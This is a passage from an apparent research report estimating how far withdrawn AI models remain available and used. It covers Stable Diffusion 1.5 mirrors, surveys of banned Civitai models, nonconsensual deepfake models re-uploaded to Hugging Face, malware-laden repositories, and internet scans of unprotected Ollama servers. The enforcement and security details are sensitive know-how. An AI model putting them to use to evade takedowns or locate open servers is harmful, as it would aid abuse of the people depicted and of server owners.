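Some mirrors are hard to find. On Hugging Face, *sd1.5backup* has no tags, doesn't have "stable-diffusion" in its title, and packs everything into one compressed file, runway.tar.gz. It also lacks a config.json file, so people could download it without raising its counter. Undiscovered copies lower M and make the withdrawal look more effective than it was. On Hugging Face the error is probably small in this case, because traffic is so concentrated. A hundred undiscovered mirrors, each with as many downloads as benjamin-paine's, would raise the March 2026 total by about 6 percent. The error from undiscovered copies on Civitai and other services could be much larger.

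One Hugging Face page offers the community mirror's weights converted for a software library called Lucid, but the hub doesn't track the page's downloads. Anyone calculating the ratio has to decide whether to count such conversions in M and then apply the same decision to E, because counting them only after the withdrawal would inflate the ratio.

Software that loads a model automatically can shift downloads from one repository to another without any user choosing to switch. In *Change model repo id*, the Hugging Face employee hysts changed an application's default model address from Runway's repository to the community mirror. People who started the application afterwards loaded the model from the mirror, perhaps without learning that the original was gone.

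Software that nobody updates has the opposite effect, because its requests to the removed address fail and don't appear in any counter. Documentation for Xinference, a program for running models, still gave the Runway address as the model's ID after the removal. Some failed requests come from people who wanted the model, while others may come only from forgotten scripts. In *License Agreement Error*, aki0327 describes getting a 404 error while trying to download the model for training, and took it for a problem with the licence. Someone replied with the address of the community mirror.

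Automated requests can therefore raise or lower the ratio. Suppose a model has 6 million monthly downloads before a withdrawal, 4 million from automated jobs and 2 million from people who download it by hand, and that nothing else changes.

| What happens after the withdrawal | Automated | By hand | Retention of all downloads | Retention of downloads by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the jobs break, everyone finds a mirror | 2 million | 2 million | 67% | 100% |
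| All jobs switch, half the people give up | 4 million | 1 million | 83% | 50% |

In the case with the higher overall ratio, the withdrawal actually stopped more people.

Repeated requests may account for much of the difference in public download counts between the two main copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Longpre and colleagues' data, which count at most one download per user per day, the community mirror has about twice the share that Comfy-Org's archive has. On the public counters in the collection, it has about nine times as many downloads. The periods differ, and the archive may have lost popularity faster. But the ratio would also be higher on the public counters if programs request the community mirror many times a day while most people download a file from the archive once.

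Only some of the users who move to newer models count toward the withdrawal's effect. A person who would have switched to a newer generator anyway reduces E. A person who switches because the old address returns an error should be counted in E but not in M. The download counters don't distinguish between the two. Users had plenty of alternatives in 2024 and 2025. For example, a repository of text encoders for Flux, a newer image generator, had 1.2 percent of downloads on Longpre and colleagues' leaderboard.

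Changes in Hugging Face's counting, such as the revision of past totals in June 2026, would affect the mirrors' figures but not the readings taken years earlier from the original. The 2023 log already contains a jump that is hard to explain as ordinary use. The counter for the Chinese language model ChatGLM2-6B rose from 648,441 on 8 August to 2,398,034 the next day. Real requests could explain the rise only if the model had at least 1.7 million downloads in one day, more than twice the total for the previous 30 days. If its owner had withdrawn the model that week and a mirror had taken over, the jump could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the withdrawal.

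### Interrupted time series

One way to estimate E is to extend the model's own trend. Researchers call this design an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the figures from before an event, continue it past the event, and measure how far the later figures depart from it. For monthly downloads, a suitable equation is

ln yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + error

Here yₜ is the number of downloads in month t, first of the original and then of all its mirrors. T is the month of the withdrawal, and Dₜ is 0 before it and 1 from that month on. The coefficient b is the trend before the withdrawal, c is the sudden change at the withdrawal, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. Because the equation uses logarithms, the estimated retention ratio k months after the withdrawal is e raised to the power c + dk. If c is −0.36 and d is −0.02, the ratio is 70 percent at the withdrawal and 55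 percent a year later.

The design needs a long series before the event to separate the trend from seasonal changes and random swings. It also needs complete download figures for the mirrors, one counting rule throughout, and no other event around the same time that could have changed downloads. Monthly figures for two years on each side would be a reasonable start.

The only public download figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from before its withdrawal are a cluster of readings from the summer of 2023 and one rounded figure from August 2024. The download counter rose by 5 percent between 29 July and 9 August 2023, but extrapolating from that growth would have greatly overestimated downloads for 2024. Lambert and Brand's daily snapshots begin in July 2025, ten months after the withdrawal.

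The first and last figures in the record still allow a rough estimate. Downloads fell from 8.20 million in August 2023 to 6 million a year later, a decline of about 2.6 percent a month. At that rate, the original would have had 3.66 million downloads a month by March 2026, and the mirrors' 1.67 million would be 46 percent of that. But two figures can't show how reliable the trend is, and people might have abandoned the model faster in 2025 than in 2023 even if Runway had not removed it.

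Hugging Face could estimate the effect much better from its internal records, if it kept those of the deleted repository. It could also test the method on invented withdrawal dates. If the equation found large "effects" in months when nothing had happened, an effect of the same size in August 2024 would be weak evidence that the withdrawal caused it.

### Comparison with models that stayed up

The comparison with similar models that can correct for a change in counting can also provide an estimate of E:

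E = original before × (comparison model after / comparison model before)

A researcher can get a more reliable estimate by using a weighted average of several models' downloads, with weights chosen so that the average closely matches the withdrawn model's downloads before the withdrawal. Either method also accounts for ageing and seasonal changes, if these affect all the models equally.

Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could be compared with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative, and Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor from Stability AI. Both remained on Hugging Face. Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 are less suitable because their official pages later began to return 404 errors.

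Hugging Face's *Text-to-Image History* lists Stable Diffusion XL at 5.33 million downloads in a month no later than May 2024, before the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the collection from March 2026 or earlier, it had 1.78 million, a fall of 67 percent. If the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 had fallen by the same percentage from 6 million, it would have had about 2 million downloads by then. The known mirrors' 1.67 million would be 84 percent of that.

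The three ways of estimating E therefore give very different answers for the same mirrors in the same month:

| Assumption about the original if it had stayed up | Expected downloads a month | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No change after August 2024 | 6.00 million | 28% |
| Its own earlier decline continues | 3.66 million | 46% |
| It declines like Stable Diffusion XL | 2.00 million | 84% |

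The third estimate is the best reasoned because it uses information about what happened to image generators after August 2024, but its data are fragile. In early 2025, one Hugging Face listing put Stable Diffusion XL at 4.1 million downloads and another at 2.72 million. Judging by the likes, the two readings were probably taken close together in time. The community mirror had 3.77 million downloads in the same months, which gives a retention ratio of 82 percent with the higher reading and 123 percent with the lower one. A ratio above 100 percent is possible, for instance if people replace broken links by downloading everything again, but here it more likely reflects noise in the counters.

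The comparison also fails if the withdrawal affected downloads of the comparison model. Some people who could no longer find Stable Diffusion 1.5 presumably chose Stable Diffusion XL instead. If they accounted for a tenth of XL's downloads in the 2026 reading, the expected downloads for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would drop from 2.00 to 1.80 million and the retention ratio would rise from 84 to 93 percent. A model from an unrelated field, such as speech recognition, would avoid this problem, but there would be less reason to expect its downloads to follow the same course.

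Stable Diffusion 1.4 is more similar to 1.5 in design and age. No download count from before the removal is available for it, so it can't show how many downloads the original lost at first, but it does provide a comparison for the mirror's later decline. Its monthly downloads fell 51 percent, from 814,000 on a Hugging Face page from December 2024 or earlier to 396,000 in the 2026 collection. The community mirror's downloads fell 49 percent between January 2025 and the same collection. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was never withdrawn, yet its downloads fell about as fast as the mirror's. If the withdrawal reduced downloads, most of the reduction probably came in the first few months, when old addresses broke and users had to look for new ones.

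### How far the case applies to other models

The evidence gives some confidence that copies kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 available from the day of the removal and still drew well over a million downloads a month more than a year later. Estimates of the retention ratio range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, too widely to support a single figure, and the case provides little evidence of how many people downloaded the copies.

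Few other withdrawn models are likely to have had conditions so favourable to continued use. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among the ten most downloaded models on the largest hub, so removing its page broke a lot of software and gave many people a reason to host or look for a replacement. Thousands of adapters also depend on its weights. Its licence allows redistribution, and people had almost two years to save the files, compared with hours or weeks for the short-lived Microsoft releases. A model with 500 downloads a month might have a single mirror with a handful of downloads, or none.

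Popularity can also lower the retention ratio. A widely integrated model receives many automated requests at a fixed address, and these stop counting as downloads as soon as the address fails. A little-known model that people download by hand has less of this traffic to lose. If one enthusiast re-uploaded it and told the few dozen people who used it, its retention ratio could exceed that of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

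## Surveys of copies left after platforms removed models

Hubs sometimes remove thousands of little-known models at once, usually after changing their rules. Tracing copies of these models requires a survey of several sites, whereas anyone can search by name for copies of the one famous model Runway withdrew. Such surveys have found many removed models that are still available. Nearly all the surveys, like the case reports, start from copies that are still online, so they can't measure what share of removed models survives.

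### How the largest survey chose its models

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image generators that their makers advertise for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict. The generators were created between October 2022 and May 2026 and were found on eight hubs. One hub is an archive site that lists models from other hubs, including some that those hubs have removed.

Wang and colleagues defined prohibited uses using the policies of the other seven hubs. They sorted the rules into ten categories, such as sexual content, violence and infringement of intellectual property, and included any use that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. A model can therefore appear in the survey even if its own hub allows that use. The largest subcategory, sexualised poses and props, covers 17,499 models. Only three of the seven hubs restrict such content, and Civitai, which hosts the most models in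 the survey, does not.

The selection had three steps:

1. Wang and colleagues entered 99 keywords based on the policies into the hubs' search engines. After keeping only full models and adapters, they had 42,906 candidates.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each candidate's title, tags, description and sample content to judge whether it turns text into images. The highest confidence score went to 28,948 candidates.
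3. GPT-5 then compared each model's page with the list of prohibited uses. For 23,947 models, at least one use received the highest score.

| Hub | Models in the survey | Average downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 1,549 |
| Archive site | 8,318 | 23,023 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 117 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | 43 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 172 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 3 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | 699 |
| ModelScope | 20 | 581 |

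To validate each GPT-5 step, two experts labelled a random sample of 500 models. When GPT-5 identified models that generate images from text, it made no false positives and found about 90 percent of such models. When it classified uses, 88 percent of its positive answers were right (its precision), and it found 94 percent of the experts' positive answers (its recall). Its mistakes included classifying a warning against political manipulation as an offer of it, and a copyright disclaimer as evidence of infringement. If the 88 percent applied to whole models, about 2,800 of the 23,947 wouldn't belong in the survey, but one model can have several labels, so the true number may differ.

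Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound because a keyword search misses models whose purpose is concealed. But the total may exceed the number of distinct models, because they count every version and every copy on another hub separately. For example, a model with three versions, all also on the archive, counts as six.

About 95 percent of the surveyed models are adapters. A fifth of all the models build on Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x, so the mirrors of version 1.5 probably keep many of these adapters usable.

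### Copies among the surveyed models

According to Wang and colleagues, hubs had mirrored 9,760 of the models, or 40.76 percent. They counted a model as mirrored if its page on the archive, SeaArt, TensorArt or LiblibAI named a source or carried a mirroring label. All 8,318 of the archive's entries count because it lists only models from elsewhere. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 models, or 9.2 percent, met this criterion.

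The 40.76 percent is the share of entries that are copies. The share of original models that have a copy could be much higher or lower. In a survey of 100 originals and 70 copies, for example, 41 percent of the entries are copies, but 70 percent of the originals have a copy if each copy is of a different original, and only 10 percent do if ten originals have seven copies each.

An entry on the archive isn't always a separate copy, because the site mostly links to files on other hubs. Of its 8,318 entries, 5,764 have at least one direct download link, and 5,680 of these have a link back to Civitai, which stops working if Civitai deletes the file. A link to a file on Hugging Face, which 2,099 entries have, is a more reliable sign of an independent copy. Other entries may have independent copies on smaller sites.

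### The 997 removed models

Wang and colleagues found 997 models on the archive that were no longer on Civitai, their original hub, but remained publicly accessible. This is good evidence that removal from one hub often leaves a model available elsewhere. Their abstract puts the share of such models at 11.99 percent without making clear that the percentage refers only to the archive's entries. Other denominators give quite different results:

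| Denominator | Number of models | The 997 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All models in the survey | 23,947 | 4.2% |
| Models on the archive | 8,318 | 12.0% |
| Models on the archive with Civitai as a source | 5,728 | 17.4% |
| Comparable models removed from Civitai | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the unknown number would give a survival rate:

survival rate = removed models with a reachable copy / all removed models

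The survey doesn't include models that Civitai deleted before anyone copied them, so calculating a minimum survival rate from the 997 requires knowing how many models of the kind surveyed Civitai removed. The minimum would be about 50 percent if it had removed 2,000, and about 5 percent if it had removed 20,000.

The 11.99 percent share can also change while survival stays the same. If the archive added another 8,318 listings, all for models still on Civitai, the share would fall to 6 percent even though no copies were lost. If Civitai then deleted the newly listed models, the share would rise to 56 percent.

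The figure of 997 is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues call these models banned but don't explain how they ruled out deletion by the owner, which can leave nearly the same error page. They also don't report testing whether each file still downloads.

All 997 came from Civitai, although it wasn't the only hub to restrict models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that TensorArt "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. The archive lists TensorArt as a source for 1,470 of the surveyed models, but none of these are among the 997. TensorArt may have lifted its restriction or hidden the models without deleting them, or the survey's check may have detected only removals from Civitai.

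### The spike of 24 April 2025

More of the surveyed models date from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive hosts 61.87 percent of that month's models, and 78.91 percent of those came from Civitai and were uploaded on 24 April. Almost half of the month's new models therefore appeared on the archive in one day. Since Civitai itself had 451 new models that month, the archive must have added at least 577 from Civitai that day.

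Civitai had tightened its rules the day before. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned several kinds of sexual content and made models of real people harder to find. Wang and colleagues describe the spike as a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced which platform developers chose.

A bulk import by the archive or its contributors is more likely than hundreds of developers acting separately. The archive's entries all come from other hubs, so 24 April may be the day somebody copied the listings. Separate developers would probably have taken days or weeks. They would also probably have posted less on Civitai afterwards, but the number of new models there barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

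The survey doesn't report who added the listings, so the evidence for an import isn't conclusive. A researcher could settle the question by comparing each listing's uploader and date with those of the original. If a few accounts added models that were already months old, it was an import. The spike in "new" models would then reflect upload dates rather than new releases, as when Stable Diffusion 1.5 reappeared in a list of new models.

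### Whose downloads the archive shows

Models on the archive average 23,023 downloads, 15 times as many as models on Civitai. Multiplying each hub's average by its number of models gives about 209 million downloads in total, 192 million (92 percent) of them for models on the archive. That share would be surprisingly high, because the archive mostly links to files elsewhere.

The archive probably copied at least some of these figures from the original hubs. The most downloaded entry in the survey, with 19 million downloads, is the archive's listing of a SeaArt model. The archive names SeaArt as a source for 5,222 of its 8,318 entries, so copied figures could greatly affect the average.

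But the surveyed models on SeaArt itself average only 172 downloads, so copying alone doesn't explain the gap. The 19-million entry doesn't fully explain it either, since the archive would still average about 20,700 without it. The archive may have selected SeaArt's most popular models, or the figures may count something else, such as images generated on the site.

These figures can't be used to measure demand after a removal until someone establishes where they come from. A copied counter would include downloads from before the removal, and adding it to the original hub's counter would count those downloads twice.

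### Deepfake models before Civitai's ban

The best-documented mass removal is Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025. Two studies counted such models on the site shortly before the ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used Civitai's public data interface to find every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14,908,183 times in total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports 33,804 adapters with Civitai's separate "person of interest" label as of 19 January 2025, or 15.27 percent of all adapters on the site. Because the two counts are close, the true number was probably in the tens of thousands.

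The models had 2,804 uploaders. One posted 975 models, and almost half posted only one each. The 100 most popular models had only 1.43 million downloads between them, just under 10 percent of the total.

Hawkins and colleagues also manually labelled 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux families of image generators. They excluded models with fewer than 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face or fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai. About 96 percent of the deepfake models they identified depicted women.

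| Hub | Deepfake models | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 1,884 | 1.48 million | Lifetime |
| Hugging Face | 197 | 77,912 | One month |

The number of models is more informative than the two download figures, which cover different periods and so can't be compared directly. Before the ban, Hugging Face had few widely used models of this kind under recognisable names.

### Re-uploads after the ban

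404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, and that payment companies had also pressured the site. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users had begun organising an archiving effort earlier that month, and some shared software for copying models in batches. The ban shows how an announced removal can increase the number of copies before it reduces new downloads.

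In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 models that Civitai had removed. The reporter identified them with Wagner and Cetinic's list of at least 50,000 deleted Civitai models, which included file hashes as well as names and old addresses. The hashes mattered because the copies had generic titles, so a search for the person's name would not have found them.

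The 50,000 figure is much higher than the January counts. Hawkins and colleagues recorded almost 2,400 new models in December 2024, and four more months at that rate would bring Wagner and Cetinic's figure to about 43,000. Faster growth in the spring or broader criteria for the list could explain the remaining difference.

Dividing 5,000 by 50,000 gives about 10 percent, the closest thing to a survival rate in any of these sources. This estimate is rough because both numbers are minimums, and the true ratio could be higher or lower. The reporter also searched for copies on only one hub and didn't state how many of the deleted models the search covered. If it covered only some of them, the true share on Hugging Face was higher. A revised version of Wagner and Cetinic's paper also gives the figure of 5,000, but it cites 404 Media, so it isn't independent confirmation.

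If 10 percent of deleted models survive, they could also account for much more than 10 percent of earlier downloads. Suppose 1,000 deleted models had a million downloads in total, including 400,000 for the 100 most popular. If archivists saved only those 100, the surviving 10 percent of models would account for 40 percent of earlier downloads. No download figures are available for the 5,000 re-uploads, so their share of downloads before or after the ban is unknown.

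A random sample from the list of deleted models would give a better estimate. If researchers searched all the main hubs for 500 of them and found copies of 60, the estimated survival rate would be 12 percent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Repeating the search with the same 500 models every few months would show how quickly the copies disappeared.

There is little evidence of how long the copies lasted. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that copies were still online more than a week after 404 Media's article. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of model addresses, and by 24 July 2025 the company had removed some of those models but not all. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face had not banned the most active ones. Transformer also mentions a model that had been online for almost five months,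 so it was uploaded around the beginning of March. Because that was before Civitai's ban, the example can't show how long models re-uploaded after the ban lasted.

### What a search of one hub misses

Wang and colleagues' results show how much a keyword search can miss. Their search of Hugging Face found 621 models, but when they followed links from the archive's entries, they found 3,820 model files there, in 942 repositories. Files and models are different units, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap.

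The repositories are hard to find by ordinary means. Of the 942, 62 percent have no description page and another 18 percent have an empty one. More than a third hold over 100 model files each. Two of them contain the same 9,982 files, of which 365 belong to models in the survey. A count of repositories would include this pair as two items. Each has a single download counter for its whole collection, so even an accurate counter couldn't show which files people wanted.

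A removal from Hugging Face may have no effect on availability. If the hub disabled one repository in the same pair, every file would still be in the other. But only 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files, so the loss of a few large accounts could remove many copies at once.

Keyword searches probably worked least well for models of real people. The survey includes 935 of them across all eight hubs, while 404 Media had found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face alone. Hugging Face may have removed many in the meantime. But uploaders usually named these models after a person, and the copies had generic titles, so general search terms would miss both.

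Following links between hubs solves part of this problem, but only where a site allows systematic searching. Surveys therefore tend to describe the sites whose contents are easiest to count. For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups to measure the use of video generators. Most offered no way to count search results, so the researchers limited their final analysis to Civitai, six Reddit forums and an archive of Civitai's models.

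Wang and colleagues also searched the code-hosting site GitHub, outside the hubs, for the models' file names and identifiers and found 1,102 projects that use 216 of the models. Only six host model files. The others refer to files stored elsewhere or require users to supply them, and may stop working after a removal. Most of the projects are general tools, such as programs for building image-generation workflows, and Wang and colleagues identified only 15 as designed for prohibited uses.

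Hosted services can keep a model in use without offering its files. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 matching entries at two companies that run models for customers, with 3,928 of them at one company. Of the 3,930 entries, 1,517 matched models that the survey found on the archive. Customers of these services don't need a local copy and don't add to a hub's download count. The companies don't publish usage figures, and the survey doesn't show how many of the 997 removed models they offer.

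### Removals from Hugging Face in 2026

The number of close substitutes that remain after a removal sometimes matters more than the number of copies. Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a language model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. In November, the same maker and other accounts still offered similar models on the hub. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed only that one.

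Stokel-Walker also reports that in July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety restrictions removed. Many of these may be too weak to help with an attack or unrelated to hacking, so a useful count of substitutes for the removed model would include only models with similar abilities. If such substitutes are available, a newcomer might lose very little even if no copy of the removed model existed.

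Download figures from before a removal can also be misleading, particularly if the uploader wants the model to look popular. In May 2026, Hugging Face removed a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed software for stealing data. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports over 200,000 downloads. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026), the repository reached about 244,000 downloads (nearly four a second) and 667 likes within 18 hours, and the attackers may have inflated both numbers.

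Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Covering the whole hub avoided the usual selection problem. Five repositories contained malicious GGUF files, about one in 650,000 overall, or one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. The scan could count only the kinds of attack it could recognise.

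The five repositories had 2,428 downloads when the researcher published the results, and 2,807 by 28 November, an increase of 16 percent. Hugging Face disabled all five. Faisal treats the 2,428 as an upper limit on the number of affected users, but it excludes the later downloads and anyone who got the files from another source.

A copy of one of the models remained on another hub after Hugging Face removed the five repositories. That gives a survival rate of one in five, though the sample is tiny. Three of the five repositories held identical copies of the surviving model, so if the other two held different models, the rate is one in three by distinct model. Both rates are minimums, because copies may exist on hubs that nobody checked. It is also unclear who posted the surviving copy. If the attackers posted it before the removal, they used two hubs from the start, and the copy is not evidence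 that someone reposted a removed model.

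## Copies and use that public counts miss

Even a thorough search of the hubs finds only public copies of a withdrawn model. Most copies are probably on machines that outsiders can't search, but some of their use leaves public traces on servers open to the internet, in hosting services' usage figures, and in published code and research papers.

### Where copies can sit unseen

The simplest hidden copy is a file on a personal disk, which stays there after the model is withdrawn. If its owner downloaded it from Hugging Face, the download counter probably rose at the time, but a file copied from a colleague's disk left no public trace.

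Many people have copies they never deliberately saved, because Hugging Face's software library caches the models it downloads. A guide from JFrog, a company that sells file storage for software teams, shows one such copy in a folder called models--sshleifer--tiny-gpt2. The folder name combines the account and title of the original repository, so people can search their own machines for a withdrawn model by its old name, unless someone has moved or renamed the files. Downloading a model to the cache normally raised the public count, but withdrawing the model doesn't delete the cached copy.

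Companies can also store models on an internal server. With JFrog's product, an administrator sets up a repository on the company's server, and developers change the hub address that Hugging Face's library uses, so its requests go to that server instead of the public hub. A thousand employees could then load a stored model without adding to the public count, and a withdrawal doesn't delete files already stored.

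JFrog's tool can record the name and checksums of every file a project downloads. A company that keeps these records could work out which of its products contain a withdrawn model, even if an employee had renamed it. Outsiders can't see these records, and the bandwidth figures Hugging Face gives organisations wouldn't show transfers from the tool's store, because they cover only traffic through the hub's delivery network.

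Cloud providers may also keep copies, each perhaps from a single download, as Lambert and Brand note. Providers often publish their catalogues, but usually not the number of customers using each model. After a withdrawal, the provider decides whether to keep offering the model.

A private copy of a model on a hub remains after the owner deletes the original repository. The hub stores the files, so it could find and remove exact copies by comparing hashes, but outside researchers cannot count private copies because they cannot see them.

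People can also share weights over peer-to-peer networks, where hubs don't count the transfers and developers can't recall the copies.

### Why past downloads don't give the present stock

The number of copies that people hold today depends on four quantities:

S = D × n × c × k

S is the stock of copies and D is the total number of downloads. The share of downloads that gave somebody a new copy is n, and c is the average number of copies that eventually came from each of these, including the first. The share of all those copies that people still keep is k. Only D is public, and the other three can vary enormously. Here are two invented models with the same download total:

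| | Model used mainly in automated tests | Model used mainly inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads (D) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that gave a new copy (n) | 5% | 50% |
| Copies from each (c) | 1.2 | 3 |
| Share still kept (k) | 30% | 80% |
| Copies today (S) | 1,800 | 120,000 |

The second model has 67 times as many surviving copies as the first. It has more surviving copies than downloads because internal copies outnumber repeated requests and deletions combined.

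Counting each user once a day would help narrow down the number of downloaders, but Hugging Face can't see copies made after a download, such as when an office copies one file to 200 machines, or tell when someone deletes a model. Researchers could ask a sample of past downloaders whether they still have the files, but people who hold a model in breach of its licence might not answer truthfully.

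### Scans of servers open to the internet

An internet scan can find copies in use that never appear on a hub. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some common installation methods, including its official Docker package, can open it to the whole internet. It doesn't require a password, so anyone who finds such a server can list its installed models.

For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for Ollama servers daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They tried Ollama's default port, the numbered channel it listens on, at every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. When a server answered, they requested its software version and list of models, but didn't run any of the models. The scan failed on three days. Over the other 362 days, it found 152,137 server addresses and 26,087 model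 names.

The number of servers online rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. About 26 percent of addresses appeared on only one day, and the median was five days. Since a server can change its address, the 152,137 addresses could belong to far fewer machines. Model names lasted longer than addresses, with a median of 18 days, and llama3:latest and mistral:latest each appeared on 360 days.

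WizardLM-2, which Microsoft deleted within hours of its release in April 2024, isn't among the ten most common model names. The tenth had 306,757 sightings, counting each address once a day, or about 847 servers on an average day. Any single name for WizardLM-2 therefore averaged at most 847 servers, roughly 6 percent of those online, and possibly far fewer. Xu and colleagues have released frequency tables of model names that might give the actual figure, but their scan began ten months after the deletion, so it can't provide a pre-deletion figure for comparison.

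Ollama's interface lets users copy a model under a new name, so a search for "wizardlm" could miss some copies. On an open server, it also lets strangers install and delete models, so the owner may not have chosen every model on the list.

Grouping models by family doesn't solve the naming problem. In Xu and colleagues' data, mistral:latest has 620,840 sightings, nearly twice as many as the whole seventh-ranked family. Yet no Mistral family appears in the top ten, so the software must put this model in another family, probably Llama. A withdrawn fine-tune could be hidden in a large family's count in the same way.

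SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes an earlier scan, run with the search company Censys, that found 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Xu and colleagues, using a different scanning system, found fewer hosts over a longer period. In the Censys scan, the 13 percent of hosts seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 percent of observations. A model's share of observations therefore mostly reflects what a minority of long-running servers have installed.

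SentinelLABS also found that 4-bit formats accounted for 72 percent of the precision levels it observed, against 19 percent for 16-bit, so a study that looked only for the original files would miss most of what these servers hold. Hosts on home and telecom networks had more models installed on average than other hosts, but fewer of them were running a model at the time of the scan. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that such machines accumulate models and run only intermittently. If so, people keep many models they rarely use, and a drop in use after a withdrawal needn't mean they have deleted their copies.

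Both scans miss nearly all private use. Xu and colleagues couldn't see servers that were behind firewalls, home routers or password-protected gateways, on other ports, or reachable only through IPv6. They also caution against applying their results to other model-serving programs, such as vLLM. Large models are probably underrepresented too, since the most common size on SentinelLABS's hosts was 8 to 14 billion weights. The largest WizardLM-2 needs much more memory than models of that size, so it would be rare on these servers even if Microsoft had never withdrawn it.

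### Token counts from hosted services

OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hosted models, records how many tokens each model processes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest published analysis of these records, covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers had no access to the request text, only to details such as the time, the model and the token count, which includes user input and model output. By late 2025, open-weight models processed about a third of all tokens on the platform.

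Token totals measure the amount of text processed, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. One person who sends a long report to a model 20 times, using 50,000 tokens each time including the answer, would add a million tokens to the total. A thousand people who each ask one question that takes 1,000 tokens would add the same amount.

OpenRouter has records for each account, so it could count the accounts that relied mainly on a model before it was withdrawn. That count would show how many customers the withdrawal could have affected, which the model's token total can't show. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper whose OpenRouter data cover 380.8 trillion tokens, reports that the average account sent 79 percent of its tokens to a single model.

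According to OpenRouter's page for WizardLM-2, no provider has served the model since 18 November 2026, so at least one company was still hosting it about 31 months after Microsoft deleted it. An earlier version of the page ranked the model 240th on the platform that week and listed a price of $0.62 per million tokens. Customers could use it for a few cents without having the hardware to run it.

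No token total for WizardLM-2 is available, but Aubakirova and colleagues' figures give an upper limit. Their ranking of open-weight developers puts Google tenth, with 0.82 trillion tokens, and doesn't include Microsoft, so all of Microsoft's open-weight models together must have processed fewer tokens than that in the period. WizardLM-2 could still have had substantial use, since 0.82 trillion tokens would cost about $508,000 at $0.62 per million.

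WizardLM-2's traffic on OpenRouter must have been zero since 18 November 2026, because the platform has had no provider to send requests to. That zero does not measure demand, and other services may still offer the model. WaveSpeedAI's undated page *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b* lists the model as online, with the same price and description as OpenRouter. The page is weak evidence of a separate copy, because WaveSpeedAI may have been passing requests to the provider OpenRouter had used.

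OpenRouter's coverage is also uneven. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data partly because it overrepresents models that people can't reach through other services. This is a flaw for their purpose, but it could make OpenRouter a good place to look for withdrawn models, which usually have no official service. The monthly top-ten lists that Lambert and Brand used would miss nearly all of them. Aubakirova and colleagues consider the platform representative of large-scale use, but acknowledge that it doesn't capture all use elsewhere. For example, a company that runs a withdrawn model on its own servers adds no tokens to OpenRouter's count.

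### References in public code

A program that loads a model from Hugging Face usually contains the repository's name, so a search of public code can show which projects depend on the model. *PeaTMOSS* (2024) describes a large-scale search of GitHub projects for the commands that load models. The researchers then analysed the structure of each file to exclude false matches, such as commands that a programmer had disabled. This left 28,575 projects. In 15,129 of them, the researchers could match the name in the command to a model in their collection, and they found 2,530 different models.

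The other 47 percent of projects had a loading command but no match. Some probably take the model's name from a settings file or from the user, and others may load models outside the collection. A count of projects that name a withdrawn model is therefore likely to be too low. It can also overstate current use, because a name stays in an abandoned project for years after anyone last ran it.

The sample code on the alpindale mirror of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 loads "alpindale/WizardLM-2-8x22B", so a search for Microsoft's original address would miss anyone who copied that code. A search for the model's title alone would find code that uses either address. Neither search would find a program that loads the weights from a folder with a different name.

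Code has one advantage over the other traces because GitHub keeps dated records of changes. A researcher could list the projects that named Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository in August 2024 and check when each switched to a mirror or another model, or stopped changing. This would show how quickly maintained software adapted to the withdrawal, but not how many people ran the software. It would also miss private code.

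### Two withdrawn datasets in later research

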